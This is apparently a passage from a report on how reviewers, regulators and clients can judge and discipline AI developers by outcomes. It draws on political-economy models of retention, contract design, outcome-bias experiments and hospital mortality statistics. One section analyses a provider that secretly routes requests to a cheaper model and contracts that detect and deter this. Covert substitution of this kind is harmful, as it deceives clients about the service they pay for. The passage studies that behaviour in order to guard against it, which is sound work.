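A developer who cuts back on care saves money now but is more likely to lose the contract. The threat of removal deters this if

saving from cutting care < added chance of removal × value of staying

The added chance of keeping the contract is the probability of removal without care minus the probability with it. *Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) derives essentially the same condition for a politician deciding how hard to work. A developer has little reason to take care if it would probably keep the contract either way or probably lose it either way.

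In the invented example, suppose a careful developer produces the good design (1 harm per 10,000 uses) and a careless one produces the poor design (3 harms). If the reviewer replaces any system that causes two or more harms in 10,000 uses, the careful developer loses the contract 26% of the time and the careless one 80% of the time. Carelessness raises the chance of losing the contract by 54 percentage points, so the threat of replacement makes care worthwhile if keeping the contract is worth at least 1.9 times what the developer saves by being careless.

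The value of staying also depends on the cutoff, because a strict reviewer removes many careful developers too. Suppose the contract pays 100 for each round of 10,000 uses, and the developer decides in each round whether to take care and values income from the next round at 90% of income now. If care costs *k* per round and a careful developer keeps the contract after each round with probability *s*, staying is worth (100 − *k*) ÷ (1 − 0.9*s*) at the start of the next round, or 90% of that now. The last column below gives the highest *k* at which the threat of removal still makes the developer take care.

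| Replace at | Careful developer removed | Careless developer removed | Added chance | Highest cost of care the threat can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 harm | 63% | 95% | 32 points | 30 |
| 2 harms | 26% | 80% | 54 points | 59 |
| 3 harms | 8% | 58% | 50 points | 72 |
| 4 harms | 2% | 35% | 33 points | 72 |
| 5 harms | 0.4% | 18% | 18 points | 61 |

A cutoff of two gives the largest added chance, but a cutoff of three can enforce more expensive care. With a cutoff of three, a careful developer loses the contract to bad luck about once in 12 rounds instead of once in four, so the contract is worth more to it. If the developer counts next round's income at only half of today's, perhaps because it expects to leave the market, the highest cost of care that any of these cutoffs can enforce falls from 72 to 31.

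### Cutoffs as discipline

The political scientist John Ferejohn published one of the first models of this kind in 1986. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, restate it and correct a mistake. In the model, all politicians are identical, and the voter sees only an incumbent's performance, which is effort multiplied by luck. The voter sets a target for each period and re-elects an incumbent who meets it. The incumbent learns how lucky the period is, then works just hard enough to meet the target, or does nothing if meeting it would take more effort than staying in office is worth.

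Because the politicians are identical, the voter neither gains nor loses by replacing one with another. Any target the voter sets is therefore believable, since the voter has no reason to spare the incumbent after a bad term. A hospital's target is less believable if changing vendors means weeks of disruption, because the vendor knows the hospital will be tempted to let a bad year pass.

Gieczewski and Li found that the voter's best targets become easier over time, at least in the case they solve completely. In that case, the incumbent's chance of re-election is 50% after the first period and rises towards 68% in later ones. Ferejohn had concluded that the voter should set the same target in every period, but he treated the value of holding office as if it didn't depend on later targets. A harder target in year five makes being in office then less attractive, which weakens effort in years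 one to four. Even a voter who has to keep one target forever should set it lower than Ferejohn did, for much the same reason that a cutoff of three is better than a cutoff of two in the table.

Safety reviewers should be cautious about copying the falling targets. The result assumes that politicians are identical, so leniency never keeps a bad one in office. Unlike those politicians, a developer rarely knows how lucky a year will be before it sets its budget.

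### Choosing among developers who differ

When developers differ in ability or conscientiousness, the reviewer's decision also determines how good the next developer is likely to be. Fearon popularised the idea that voters use elections to select good politicians as well as to punish bad results. By the time of the election the bad term is over, so a voter who has learned something about the incumbent has reason to choose whoever is likely to do better next. The voter will therefore keep an incumbent who is still probably better than the challenger, even after threatening to vote them out for bad results.

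Ashworth and colleagues work this out in a two-period model. Public services depend on the politician's effort and ability and on chance, and the voter sees only the services. Nobody faces re-election after the second period, so whoever holds office then does the minimum. The voter therefore cares only about ability, and re-elects the incumbent if the record makes them more likely than the challenger to have high ability. The incumbent still works in the first period because good results look like ability, so voting to select able politicians also disciplines them.

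Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram studied retention over an indefinite horizon, where agents differ from one another and the principal cannot see their actions. In their model, the principal judges each incumbent only on that incumbent's own record and never takes back anyone already removed. Later models often keep both features.

Stronger incentives can make the record less informative about ability. Ashworth and colleagues show that this happens when effort and ability are substitutes, meaning that extra effort helps a weak politician more than a strong one. They give an example in which 60% of politicians are able:

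| Effort | Services from a less able politician | Services from an able politician |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 | 36 |
| Medium | 35 | 37 |
| High | 38 | 39 |

The incumbent chooses medium effort if holding office is worth 5 and high effort if it is worth 10. The higher value raises average services in the first period from 36.2 to 38.6. But at high effort the two kinds of politician differ by only one unit, a difference that random variation can easily hide, so the probability of having an able politician in the second period drops from 76% to 69%. Average services in that period fall from 27.5 to 24.9, and the voter is slightly worse off overall.

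Utah's physician checks probably work like extra effort of this kind. If physicians catch enough errors that a good design causes 0.8 harms per 10,000 renewals and a poor one 1.2, patients are safer than with either design alone. But three harms in 10,000 renewals would then be 2.3 times as probable under the poor design as under the good one, compared with 3.7 times in the original example.

Effort and ability can also be complements. A developer with good monitoring may get ten real fixes from ten extra engineers, while one without it doesn't know what to fix. In that case stronger incentives improve both the current results and the reviewer's information. Ashworth and colleagues also find that when nearly all candidates are good, or nearly all are bad, the voter gains little from selection and should prefer more effort.

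Outsiders can't conclude from a lenient cutoff that incentives are weak. If effort masks ability, a bad result is weaker evidence against the incumbent, so a voter who already favours the incumbent may set a lower cutoff when expecting more effort.

*Electoral Accountability and Responsive Democracy* (Duggan and Martinelli, 2019) shows that voters demand increasingly good results as office becomes extremely valuable. Under some further assumptions about politicians' preferences, even the worst kind of politician delivers those results and wins re-election with probability close to one. Voters get strong results now, but those results give them almost no help in choosing politicians for later. Politicians may also overshoot, for example by overstimulating the economy to look competent. A medical system that sent nearly every patient to a physician would be a comparable overreaction to a strict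 harm threshold. A good record also does not prevent a developer from behaving differently after review ends.

### Why weak discipline can lead to good selection

These models mostly cover short horizons. Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, ask what the power to replace achieves in the long run, when it is the only power voters have. Each period of their model goes like this:

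1. The current voter looks at the incumbent's record and either keeps them or draws a newcomer from an unlimited pool, possibly at a small cost.
2. The officeholder works or shirks, and nobody else sees which.
3. Everyone sees a result, which carries some information about effort but never proves that the officeholder shirked.

A fixed share of politicians are good types, who always work. The rest are opportunists, who value office at 1 per period and lose κ, which is less than 1, if they work. They discount the next period by a factor δ. Each voter votes once and wants as much effort as possible in the current period.

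Kartik and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. Under full effort, every officeholder works in every period. Under eventual full effort, officeholders may shirk at first, but after some point none of them shirks again.

Whether full effort is possible depends on a condition they call Full Effort Incentives. It holds if voters could keep opportunists working in every period just by rewarding good results with retention, in a world without good types. This requires work to be cheap enough, results informative enough and politicians patient enough. For results that are simply pass or fail and reflect effort correctly with probability *p*, the condition is

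δ ≥ κ ÷ (*p* − (1 − *p*)(1 − κ))

If working costs half the value of office and results are right 80% of the time, δ must be at least 0.71. If they are right only 60% of the time, δ would have to be at least 1.25, which no politician can reach. In the invented example with the 90% discount, the condition holds as long as care costs no more than 72 out of 100.

Their main theorem is that three statements are equivalent: the condition fails, no equilibrium has full effort, and *all* equilibria have eventual full effort. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone.)

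| Can the threat of removal keep opportunists working? | Full effort from the start | Eventual full effort |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | In some equilibria | In some equilibria, but not all |
| No | Never | In every equilibrium |

The second row is the surprising one. If voters can't discipline opportunists, they are certain to end up with a good politician.

Voters eventually remove every opportunist. Suppose one stayed in office forever, so that voters' beliefs about them eventually settled. In one case, the opportunist works every period and so looks exactly like a good type, but with no risk of removal they would have no reason to work. In the other, voters become nearly sure that the politician is an opportunist. If the opportunist then shirks, voters replace them. If the opportunist still works, it can only be because there is a real risk of removal, and sooner or later they would be removed.

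Newcomers sometimes shirk, so a voter who trusts the incumbent enough won't replace them with one. Every good type has some chance of reaching that level of trust and never falling below it. The pool of candidates is unlimited, so eventually a good type does this and stays in office.

If care cost more than 72 in the invented example, no cutoff could enforce it. For a rough estimate of what would happen then, suppose that every opportunist always cuts care, and that the reviewer checks the system after every 10,000 uses and replaces it once its whole record is more probable under a poor design than a good one. The reviewer would replace about four in five poor systems at the first check and the rest eventually. A good system would have about a two-in-three chance of never being replaced. If 70% of the pool is good, the reviewer would try about two systems on average to find a good one that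 it never replaces. If 10% is good, it would try about 15.

The word "eventually" obscures the harm from those 15 systems. Kartik and colleagues show that when good types are rare and replacement is easy, a new opportunist almost certainly shirks, so a newcomer looks like a very bad choice. Voters still replace an incumbent opportunist whose record becomes bad enough to make a newcomer look better. In the meantime, the public lives with a series of shirkers.

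Even when the threat of removal can keep opportunists working, a bad equilibrium is also possible. In the one Kartik and colleagues construct, new opportunists work some of the time. Voters keep an incumbent with only passes but remove one who fails after a pass, even if the record as a whole makes that incumbent look better than a newcomer. They do this because they expect an opportunist with such a record to shirk, and the opportunist does shirk because removal is coming anyway. Voters eventually remove every incumbent, including the good ones. Kartik and colleagues show that any equilibrium without eventual full effort must include removals of incumbents who look better than average.

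A reviewer's strict rule can therefore be self-defeating even when incentives are strong. If developers expect to lose the contract after one bad quarter whatever they do next, they have no reason to spend money on improving the next one.

### Where AI systems differ from politicians

A politician holds one office, but a developer can sell copies of one system to 100 hospitals. Because every copy follows the same policy, the hospitals learn 100 times as fast if they pool their records. If each hospital decides alone after 10,000 uses, about a quarter of them will drop a good system at a cutoff of two harms, and a hospital that replaces one copy with another still has the same policy. Selling copies also weakens the threat of replacement. If only one of the 100 hospitals reviews its results, the developer risks only 1% of its contracts by taking less care over the system they all use.

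There may also be only a few vendors, whereas the theorem assumes an unlimited pool and that removed vendors never return. A reviewer would then have to consider taking back a vendor they had removed. Kartik and colleagues say selection could be certain only if at least one vendor were good, but they leave the case of few vendors open. They mention ongoing work by S. Nageeb Ali on a model with just two politicians, in which all equilibria of a certain kind reach lasting effort, but through incentives rather than selection.

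The quality of the pool of newcomers can change. In the model, each newcomer has the same probability of being good, independently of the others. In practice, vendors who build on the same underlying AI model are not independent, and better vendors may leave a market that keeps removing them for bad luck. Vendors in the model also never change type, whereas a careful company can become careless under a new owner.

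Companies also retire systems for their own reasons. Kartik and colleagues consider politicians who sometimes leave office by chance. No good politician then stays forever, so full effort cannot last when the threat of removal is too weak. But if such departures are rare, and politicians value the future as much as before, a good type is in office almost all the time. How well this applies to AI companies depends on what the "type" is. If it is the company's habit of taking care, its reputation should survive a new version, but if quality depends on the luck of each training run, every new version is partly a new draw from the pool.

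Unlike the model's voters, a regulator stays around and can plan ahead. With a single long-lived voter, Kartik and colleagues can no longer show that selection works. A patient voter might remove a well-regarded incumbent for strategic reasons, so good types might never build up enough trust to be safe from removal. If there are no good types, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone shirks.

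### Paying for a service the client can leave

Removal is all or nothing for the developer, but a client who buys an AI service can also make payment depend on results. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies a provider who promises a high-quality model but can secretly send requests to a cheaper one. Both models sometimes fail, so the client can't tell from a bad answer whether the provider switched models. The client can leave at any time, and the provider doesn't know when they will.

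Paying the provider for each success fails if the client leaves after the first one, as a mathematician who needs only one proof might. The provider then gets one payment whichever model it uses, so it prefers the model with the lower cost per success. In the public leaderboard figures for coding agents that Velasevic and colleagues use, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50%, but Opus cost 3.4 times as much, or about 2.75 times as much per solved task. Raising the payment doesn't help, because the provider would receive the higher payment with either model.

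Paying only for a perfect record is the cheapest scheme on average when the contract has a fixed length. It fails if the client leaves after the first failure, because the record is then never perfect and the provider is never paid. The provider can only reduce its losses by using the cheaper model. Limiting the contract's length doesn't fix this. In one of their examples, the contract lasts at most two rounds, the good model succeeds three times in four, and the bad one costs nothing and succeeds one time in four. If the client leaves after a first-round success, the provider earns twice as much with the bad model.

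The solution uses the running likelihood ratio from the sequential test, here for the cheap model against the promised one. Whenever the client leaves, they pay a fixed sum if the ratio is at most 1, and nothing if it is higher. Velasevic and colleagues prove that among all contracts that keep the provider honest under every exit rule they allow, this one has the lowest maximum payment. The sum has to be at least

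extra cost of the promised model ÷ largest added chance of catching the cheap one

for the exit rule that makes this figure highest. This is the condition for a working threat again, with the payment in place of the value of staying. In the invented example, with a single check after 10,000 uses, the largest added chance is the 54 points at a cutoff of two, so the payment must be at least 1.9 times what the provider saves by cheating.

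Under the cheapest contract, an honest provider in this example would go unpaid 26% of the time. The client can reduce this to at most 5% by withholding payment only when the ratio is above 20, the cutoff from the sequential test. But the client then catches fewer cheaters, so the payment in the example has to rise from 1.9 to 5.5 times the saving.

To use the ratio, the client must know how often each model succeeds. Velasevic and colleagues also give a version for clients who don't know this. The provider promises an average quality level, and the client in effect bets a small stake on each result falling below it. If the client's winnings grow too large, the client doesn't pay the provider. A provider who keeps the promise has the same guarantee as before. The client still needs both models' success rates and costs to calculate the payment.

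Velasevic and colleagues ran their calculations with the leaderboard's success rates and costs for language models. For Opus 4.1 against 3.7 Sonnet, over contracts of 25 to 200 tasks, protecting honest providers better and allowing longer contracts both made the contract more expensive. The betting version cost almost as little as the full one if the stake was close to its best value. They also designed a contract to make a provider use Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 72% of tasks, instead of 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 54%. The contract deterred every other Claude model on the leaderboard too, but in general a contract designed against one cheap model may fail to deter another that is both worse and more expensive.

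No real provider took part, so the tests show how much such contracts would cost if providers behaved as the theory assumes. The leaderboard has only 50 tasks, which leaves an error of about seven points on each success rate. The gap between Opus and Sonnet is 11 points, and if the true gap is smaller, the payment has to be larger. The client also has to be able to dictate terms, which a hospital with two possible vendors probably can't do. Each coding task gives a clear pass or fail, whereas serious harm from a medical system might show up once in thousands of uses.

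### Inspecting or testing first

A reviewer who can look at the system before or after the harm doesn't have to rely on the threat alone. Gillis and colleagues put numbers on this in their lending example, where the regulator wants the risky rule only in good times but the lender always earns more from it. These are the results if *c* is the cost of an inspection:

| What the regulator does | Regulator's payoff | Lender's profit |
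|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 4 |
| Punishes bad outcomes harshly | 2 | 2.5 |
| Inspects the rule before every release | 2.75 − *c* | 3.75 |
| Inspects only after a bad outcome | 2.75 − *c*/4 | 3.75 |

Harsh punishment makes the lender give up the risky rule, so the regulator gains nothing and the lender loses. Inspecting before every release is better than doing nothing if it costs less than 0.75. Inspecting only after a bad outcome is worth it if it costs up to 3.

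Gillis and colleagues mention that a milder penalty, which only takes away the lender's profit, would also lead to the right choice in both cases. It would give the regulator the full 2.75 without any inspection. But the penalty has to be set precisely, and taking away the profit might not be enough if the lender could sometimes succeed by chance with the risky rule in what looked like bad times. They conclude that judging by outcomes can be enough when the conditions of use closely match the training data and the regulator can punish effectively.

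An inspector of a modern AI system usually sees only a simplified explanation of it. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) ask whether regulators should therefore allow only models simple enough to understand completely. They find that this is usually wasteful, unless the developer's goals are very different from the regulator's or the best model is simple anyway. They find it better to allow complex models and choose an explanation aimed at the specific conflict between developer and regulator, rather than one that captures the model's average behaviour.

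They tested this by training a model on US credit records, with more than 500 features and over 200,000 borrowers, and acting as both the lender and a regulator concerned about fairness. Without regulation, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants. A general explanation let the regulator reduce the gap to 0.9 points, and a targeted one to almost zero. A very simple model reduced it by only one point and predicted repayment considerably worse. The regulator already knew about this concern and could measure it. An explanation can't target a problem nobody has thought of, but a harm count may reveal one even if nobody knows where in the model it comes from.

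Developers may also honestly disagree with regulators about the risk. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows why this disagreement undermines penalties for harm. If developers and society agree about the risks, a tax equal to the harm done to the public leads developers to test and release as society would want. A developer who is more optimistic than society expects to pay little tax and releases too much. The regulator could tax optimistic developers more, but then every developer would claim to be pessimistic to avoid the higher tax.

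A threat of removal has the same weakness, because its effect depends on how much the developer believes cutting care raises the chance of removal. In the invented example, with a cutoff of three harms, suppose the developer wrongly believes that cutting care leads to 1.5 harms per 10,000 uses, when the true figure is 3. It then expects cutting care to raise the chance of removal by 11 percentage points instead of 50, and the highest cost of care at which the threat still works drops from 72 to 37.

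Guerreiro and colleagues propose limiting the number of users instead. If the expected harm outweighs the benefit, the regulator first allows only a trial, then uses the results to decide whether to approve the system for everyone or order its withdrawal. If the expected harm is low, the developer can release it to everyone immediately. The limit works whatever the developer believes, even if the developer can't pay for the harm it causes. The best trial is larger when the information is worth more and smaller when the trial itself is more dangerous. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example. Utah's pilot has a similar structure.

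In the model, the trial either produces information about the risk or it doesn't, and under favourable assumptions a tiny trial is enough. That is too optimistic for rare harms, since Utah's 1,250 closely reviewed patients could reveal little about them. The developer also doesn't choose how much care to take during the trial, so Guerreiro and colleagues don't address the selection problem that Ashworth and colleagues raise. They also judge every outcome by society's beliefs about the risk. If the developer is right and the regulator is too pessimistic, the trial delays a useful product.

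The proposal also depends on being able to undo the release. If that is impossible, a trial is useless, so Guerreiro and colleagues have the regulator decide once and approve only systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

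## How people judge from outcomes in experiments

The calculations so far assume a reviewer who gives each harm its correct weight. Psychologists and political scientists have tested whether people do this, using experiments in which the researchers know the truth because they wrote the case or set up the game. Participants usually blame decision-makers for bad luck, even after learning the odds.

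### When a bad result is evidence

A bad result can be good evidence of a bad decision when the decision-maker knew something the judge does not, as Baron and Hershey (1988) explain in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. Suppose a physician renews a prescription and the patient has a severe reaction. A judge who hasn't seen the patient's notes can reasonably suspect that the physician missed a warning in them. If the judge has read the notes and found no warning, the reaction is no further evidence about the quality of the decision, and it would be a mistake to judge the physician more harshly because of it.

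Outcomes can also teach a judge about the odds in similar cases. Someone drawing cards from a deck of unknown make-up learns a little about the deck from each card, but they would learn nothing about an ordinary deck that is shuffled after every draw. In the invented example, three harms in 10,000 uses should worry the reviewer, who doesn't know the system's harm rate. If the reviewer knew the rate was 1 per 10,000, they should treat the three harms as bad luck.

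The less a reviewer can see, the more sense it makes to judge by results. Baron and Hershey add that results are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew, as a vendor protecting a contract may. But if an official in Utah opens Doctronic's log of a prescription renewal and sees that the decision was sound given the patient's answers, the official should not change that judgment because the patient later fell ill. The experiments on outcome bias test whether people can disregard the outcome in such cases.

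### The same decision after a success and after a death

Baron and Hershey gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician goes ahead. The students rated each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct) and were told to judge the thinking behind it. Some cases differed only in whether the treatment worked, and each student rated both versions, which were placed far apart in the list.

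On the stated numbers, the operation is a good choice because it adds nearly four years of life on average, even after allowing for the 8% who die. The students rated the physician 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 on average. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons, the failed version higher in 9%, and both the same in 46%. Many of those who gave the same rating said they had repeated an answer they remembered, so the design probably understated the bias.

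Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 adults recruited online. They published their hypotheses and methods in advance. Each participant read only one version of the case, which is closer to real life, where a judge sees one outcome. To continue, participants had to correctly answer questions about the case, including what share of patients die from the operation.

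| Study | Who decided to operate | Mean rating after success | Mean rating after death or failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Baron and Hershey | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The differences in the newer study equal 1.10 standard deviations for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, which are large effects for psychology. The replication index in FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* lists this study as the only replication of the 1988 paper and as successful. The newer study used only one scenario, and the original's other cases suggest that the size of the bias varies a lot. In one of those cases, the students judged a physician who had ordered a worthless test, and the outcome made almost no difference.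 Neither study had a group who learned no outcome, so we can't tell whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

The participants may have suspected that the physician knew something the case left out, which would make the outcome legitimate evidence. Cases in which the patient made the decision partly test this explanation, because a patient is less likely to have hidden medical knowledge. The bias was smaller in those cases but still present.

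People also disagree about whether outcomes should count. Baron and Hershey's subjects said they should not, but only eight people had answered that question. Aiyer and colleagues asked all their participants, and the average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Some may have thought the question was about weighing possible outcomes before deciding, which any good decision-maker does. Only 44 participants said that the outcome should not count, and their ratings were still 0.75 points higher after a success. When participants explained their ratings, about one in six mentioned the outcome. A reviewer who sincerely reports judging only the developer's conduct may therefore be wrong about what influenced them.

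Knowing the outcome also changes what people think was foreseeable. In a 1975 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, people who knew how an episode had ended overestimated how likely that ending had seemed to people who didn't know. Baron and Hershey removed this hindsight bias by stating the probabilities, but the outcome still affected the ratings. In a real incident review nobody states the probabilities, so both errors can make the judgment harsher. A reviewer may decide that the developer should have seen the failure coming, and then judge the developer more harshly for the failure itself.

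In both experiments, though, participants should have given the outcome no weight. A reviewer who can't inspect a system should give outcomes substantial weight, so these studies don't show whether that reviewer would overreact or underreact to three harms. Testing that requires an experiment in which past results predict future ones.

### Keeping or replacing an incumbent

Huber, Hill and Lenz (2012), in *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making*, ran three experiments in which participants judged an incumbent on its past performance. Earlier research on real elections had suggested that voters judge governments badly, but real elections are complicated enough to allow other explanations. The experiments therefore used simple games. Every period of the incumbent's performance was equally informative, so the best rule was to weigh all periods equally and keep the incumbent if it looked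 better than a likely replacement. The researchers told participants to weigh the periods equally and paid them in a way that rewarded doing so.

Participants departed from the rule in three ways:

- They gave recent performance too much weight when they learned of the election close to the time of voting.
- The result of a lottery that had nothing to do with the incumbent, but changed the participants' own earnings, affected their votes.
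- Rhetoric that drew attention to recent performance made them weigh it more heavily.

The invented example illustrates how such habits could worsen decisions. A reviewer who has watched a system for 20,000 uses and counts every harm should replace it at four or more, which removes 14% of good systems and keeps 15% of poor ones. A reviewer who looks only at the latest 10,000 uses, with a cutoff of two, removes 26% of good systems and keeps 20% of poor ones. An irrelevant mood could do even more damage. If bad news about another product leads the reviewer to replace at one harm in 10,000 uses instead of two, they remove 63% of good systems.

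Favouring recent results can be reasonable when a system changes. The incumbents in these games had a fixed quality, like an AI model that nobody updates. After an update, the older part of the record may come from a system that no longer exists.

In laboratory elections that Jonathan Woon reported in 2012, voters punished poor results, whereas the models described earlier predict that they will look ahead and select good candidates. The two approaches lead to different decisions when the replacements are poor. In the invented example, if only 30% of replacements are good, a reviewer who looks ahead keeps a system with three harms, while one who punishes replaces it and leaves the public slightly worse off.

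Punishment may still be justified, despite that drawback, as a way to discipline developers. Baron and Hershey similarly argue that, in liability, punishing people more for worse consequences can be a sensible general rule, because severe harm is a clue to negligence and a simple rule sets a clear precedent. But it is a mistake to treat the punishment as proof that the decision was bad.

### Errors by algorithms and by people

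The experiments above concern human decision-makers, but Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people forgive a machine's errors as readily as a person's. In their first study, 361 participants played admissions officers and predicted real business students' percentile rank in their class from eight facts, such as test scores and essay quality. They could bet on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model built from the same kind of data. They earned a dollar for each of ten forecasts within five percentiles of the truth.

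Before choosing, some participants went through 15 practice forecasts with feedback. One group saw the model's results, another saw their own, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. The model was the better choice for everyone, since its forecasts missed by about 22 percentiles on average and the participants' own missed by about 27.

Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even if they had watched it beat them. Seeing their own larger mistakes did not significantly reduce their willingness to bet on themselves. The same pattern appeared in two online studies, the larger with 1,036 people, in which participants ranked US states by airline passengers. The model made about half as much error as they did. The pattern also appeared when participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's. Across the five studies, 83% of those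 who saw both forecasters' results saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it.

Some loss of confidence was reasonable, since a person who expects a sophisticated model to be nearly right should think less of it after seeing it miss by 23 percentiles. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among those who saw only the model. The choice that followed is harder to excuse, because the people who saw both forecasters had the information they needed to compare them. After seeing the model perform, participants were on average about equally confident in both forecasters, and most still bet on the human. They seem to have required the model to be clearly better, or perhaps judged it against perfection, and either would be the wrong benchmark for a reviewer.

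Among participants who had seen the model outperform the human forecaster, the effect fell short of statistical significance in one of the four studies that tested it. Participants were also more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, so Dietvorst and colleagues suggested that aversion may be stronger in people whose own forecasts the algorithm might replace. Physicians who judge a system that renews prescriptions are in roughly that position.

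Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) later tested a way to reduce this reaction. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, they again had participants choose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's, and found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A hospital that lets its physicians override a system may therefore keep their support for longer after an error, but that support is not evidence that the system has become safer.

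According to the review in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026), later research by Jennifer Logg and colleagues identified conditions under which people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, and Noah Castelo and colleagues found that aversion to algorithms is stronger for subjective tasks that seem to need human insight. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) also describes both preference for algorithms and aversion to them as dependent on context.

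These results conflict less than they appear to. In the 2015 studies, participants who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human forecasts. People may well start out trusting an algorithm and then quickly lose that trust once they see it err. If so, a public that welcomes a new AI system can turn against it after a few incidents, even if it causes fewer harms than the people it replaced. This may explain part of the public reaction to robotaxi incidents.

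Studies disagree more sharply about expertise. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* reports that aversion is often stronger among experts in the relevant field. But *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the general public rejected correct advice from an AI system at nearly the same rate, 44.4% and 45.1%. Cadets are still in training, so they may not count as experts. The study also measured only whether people followed correct advice, which they may reject simply because they trust their own answer. It doesn't show how either group would react after watching the system make a mistake.

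### Who gets the blame

A harm can also change how responsible people hold someone. In Elaine Walster's 1966 experiment, people judged a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage was worse. A 2008 French experiment by Tostain and Lebreuilly found the same for an unintentional road accident. In the heart case, however, Aiyer and colleagues found that participants held the decision-maker more responsible after a success (6.0 out of 7 on average) than after a failure (5.5). Responsibility for a success is probably a kind of credit, so a single question may be measuring both credit and blame.

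All of these decision-makers were human, and nobody had to divide the blame between a person and a machine. The closest evidence is a 2013 paper by Victoria Shaffer and colleagues, cited by Dietvorst and colleagues, which found that people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person. A physician who relies on an AI system and has a bad result could therefore be criticized for consulting the system as well as for the result. That gives physicians a reason to override the system even when it is right, and those overrides then become part of its record.

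### From students to regulators

Most of these participants were students or online workers who lost little by being wrong. A regulator has more time, a longer record, colleagues who can object and perhaps a statistician. But a regulator also faces journalists and injured families, and may be more likely to lose their job for wrongly keeping a system than for wrongly replacing one. The experiments don't show which of these influences is stronger.

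The evidence from working professionals is thin, but it gives little reason to think they are immune to outcome bias. In a 1981 study by Mitchell and Kalb, nurses read about a colleague's mistake, such as leaving a bed railing down, and held the colleague more responsible if the patient fell. Some of that may have been reasonable, since a fall could suggest that the patient had been restless. Aiyer and colleagues cite research showing that professional basketball coaches are more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even a narrow one that gives them almost no information. They also cite work suggesting that outcome bias weakens with seniority but grows when people are thinking about their professional identity.

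A natural remedy is to set the rule before the results come in, though the experiments support this only indirectly. Huber and colleagues' participants had instructions and a financial incentive to weigh the record evenly, and still did not. Asking people to look at the decision first seems to help more. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues in which outcome bias shrank when evaluators' attention was drawn to the decision-maker's intentions before they gave their ratings. A regulator could copy this by having one official assess the logged decision before learning what happened to the patient.

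The control group in the 2015 forecasting study in effect committed to a forecaster before seeing any errors, and it chose the model, which was the better forecaster, more often than the groups who had watched the model perform. That worked only because the model was better. If the model had been worse, the same choice would have committed participants to the worse forecaster. A reviewer should therefore commit to a cutoff on harms and a benchmark, and leave open which system will pass. The experiments did not test whether an official would keep to such a cutoff after a death.

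## What hospitals and schools learned from judging by results

Regulators have long judged hospitals by how many of their patients die, and some school districts judge teachers by their pupils' test scores. These results, like those of a deployed AI system, depend partly on quality and partly on luck. Statisticians now have enough history to estimate how many of the judgments are wrong. The share is large in both fields, though in schools a very strict rule may still be worth having.

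### Too few operations to judge by

Dimick, Welch and Birkmeyer (2004) studied seven operations whose death rates experts had recommended as a measure of hospital quality. They calculated how many of each operation a hospital must perform for a doubled death rate to be reliably detected, then checked how many US hospitals performed that many. The minimum was 219 for heart bypass surgery and 2,668 for hip replacement, because so few patients die from hip replacement.

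| Operation | Hospitals with enough cases |
|---|---|
| Heart bypass | 90% |
| Opening the skull (craniotomy) | 33% |
| Children's heart surgery | 25% |
| Repair of an abdominal aortic aneurysm | 8% |
| Removal of part of the pancreas | 2% |
| Removal of part of the oesophagus | 1% |
| Hip replacement | under 1% |

According to *Assessment of variation in 30‐day mortality following cancer surgeries among older adults*, over three years a quarter of US hospitals performed fewer than ten cancer operations on patients in traditional Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans.

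A small number of operations can also make a hospital look safer than it is. MDedge's *Hospital mortality reports are not always best measure* describes a study of hospitals that had recorded no deaths from a given operation. Their later death rates were close to those of other hospitals for colon cancer surgery (6.0% against 6.6%) and lung cancer surgery (5.1% against 5.3%), but higher for pancreatic cancer surgery (11.2% against 8.7%). These hospitals had performed fewer operations than the others, so they were more likely to record no deaths by chance.

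### Reading a funnel plot

If the true death rate after an operation is 10% at every hospital, a hospital that performs 100 a year will usually report a rate between 4% and 16%, and one that performs 500 will usually report between about 7% and 13%. Small hospitals will therefore be concentrated at both the top and the bottom of a league table, as *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?* points out.

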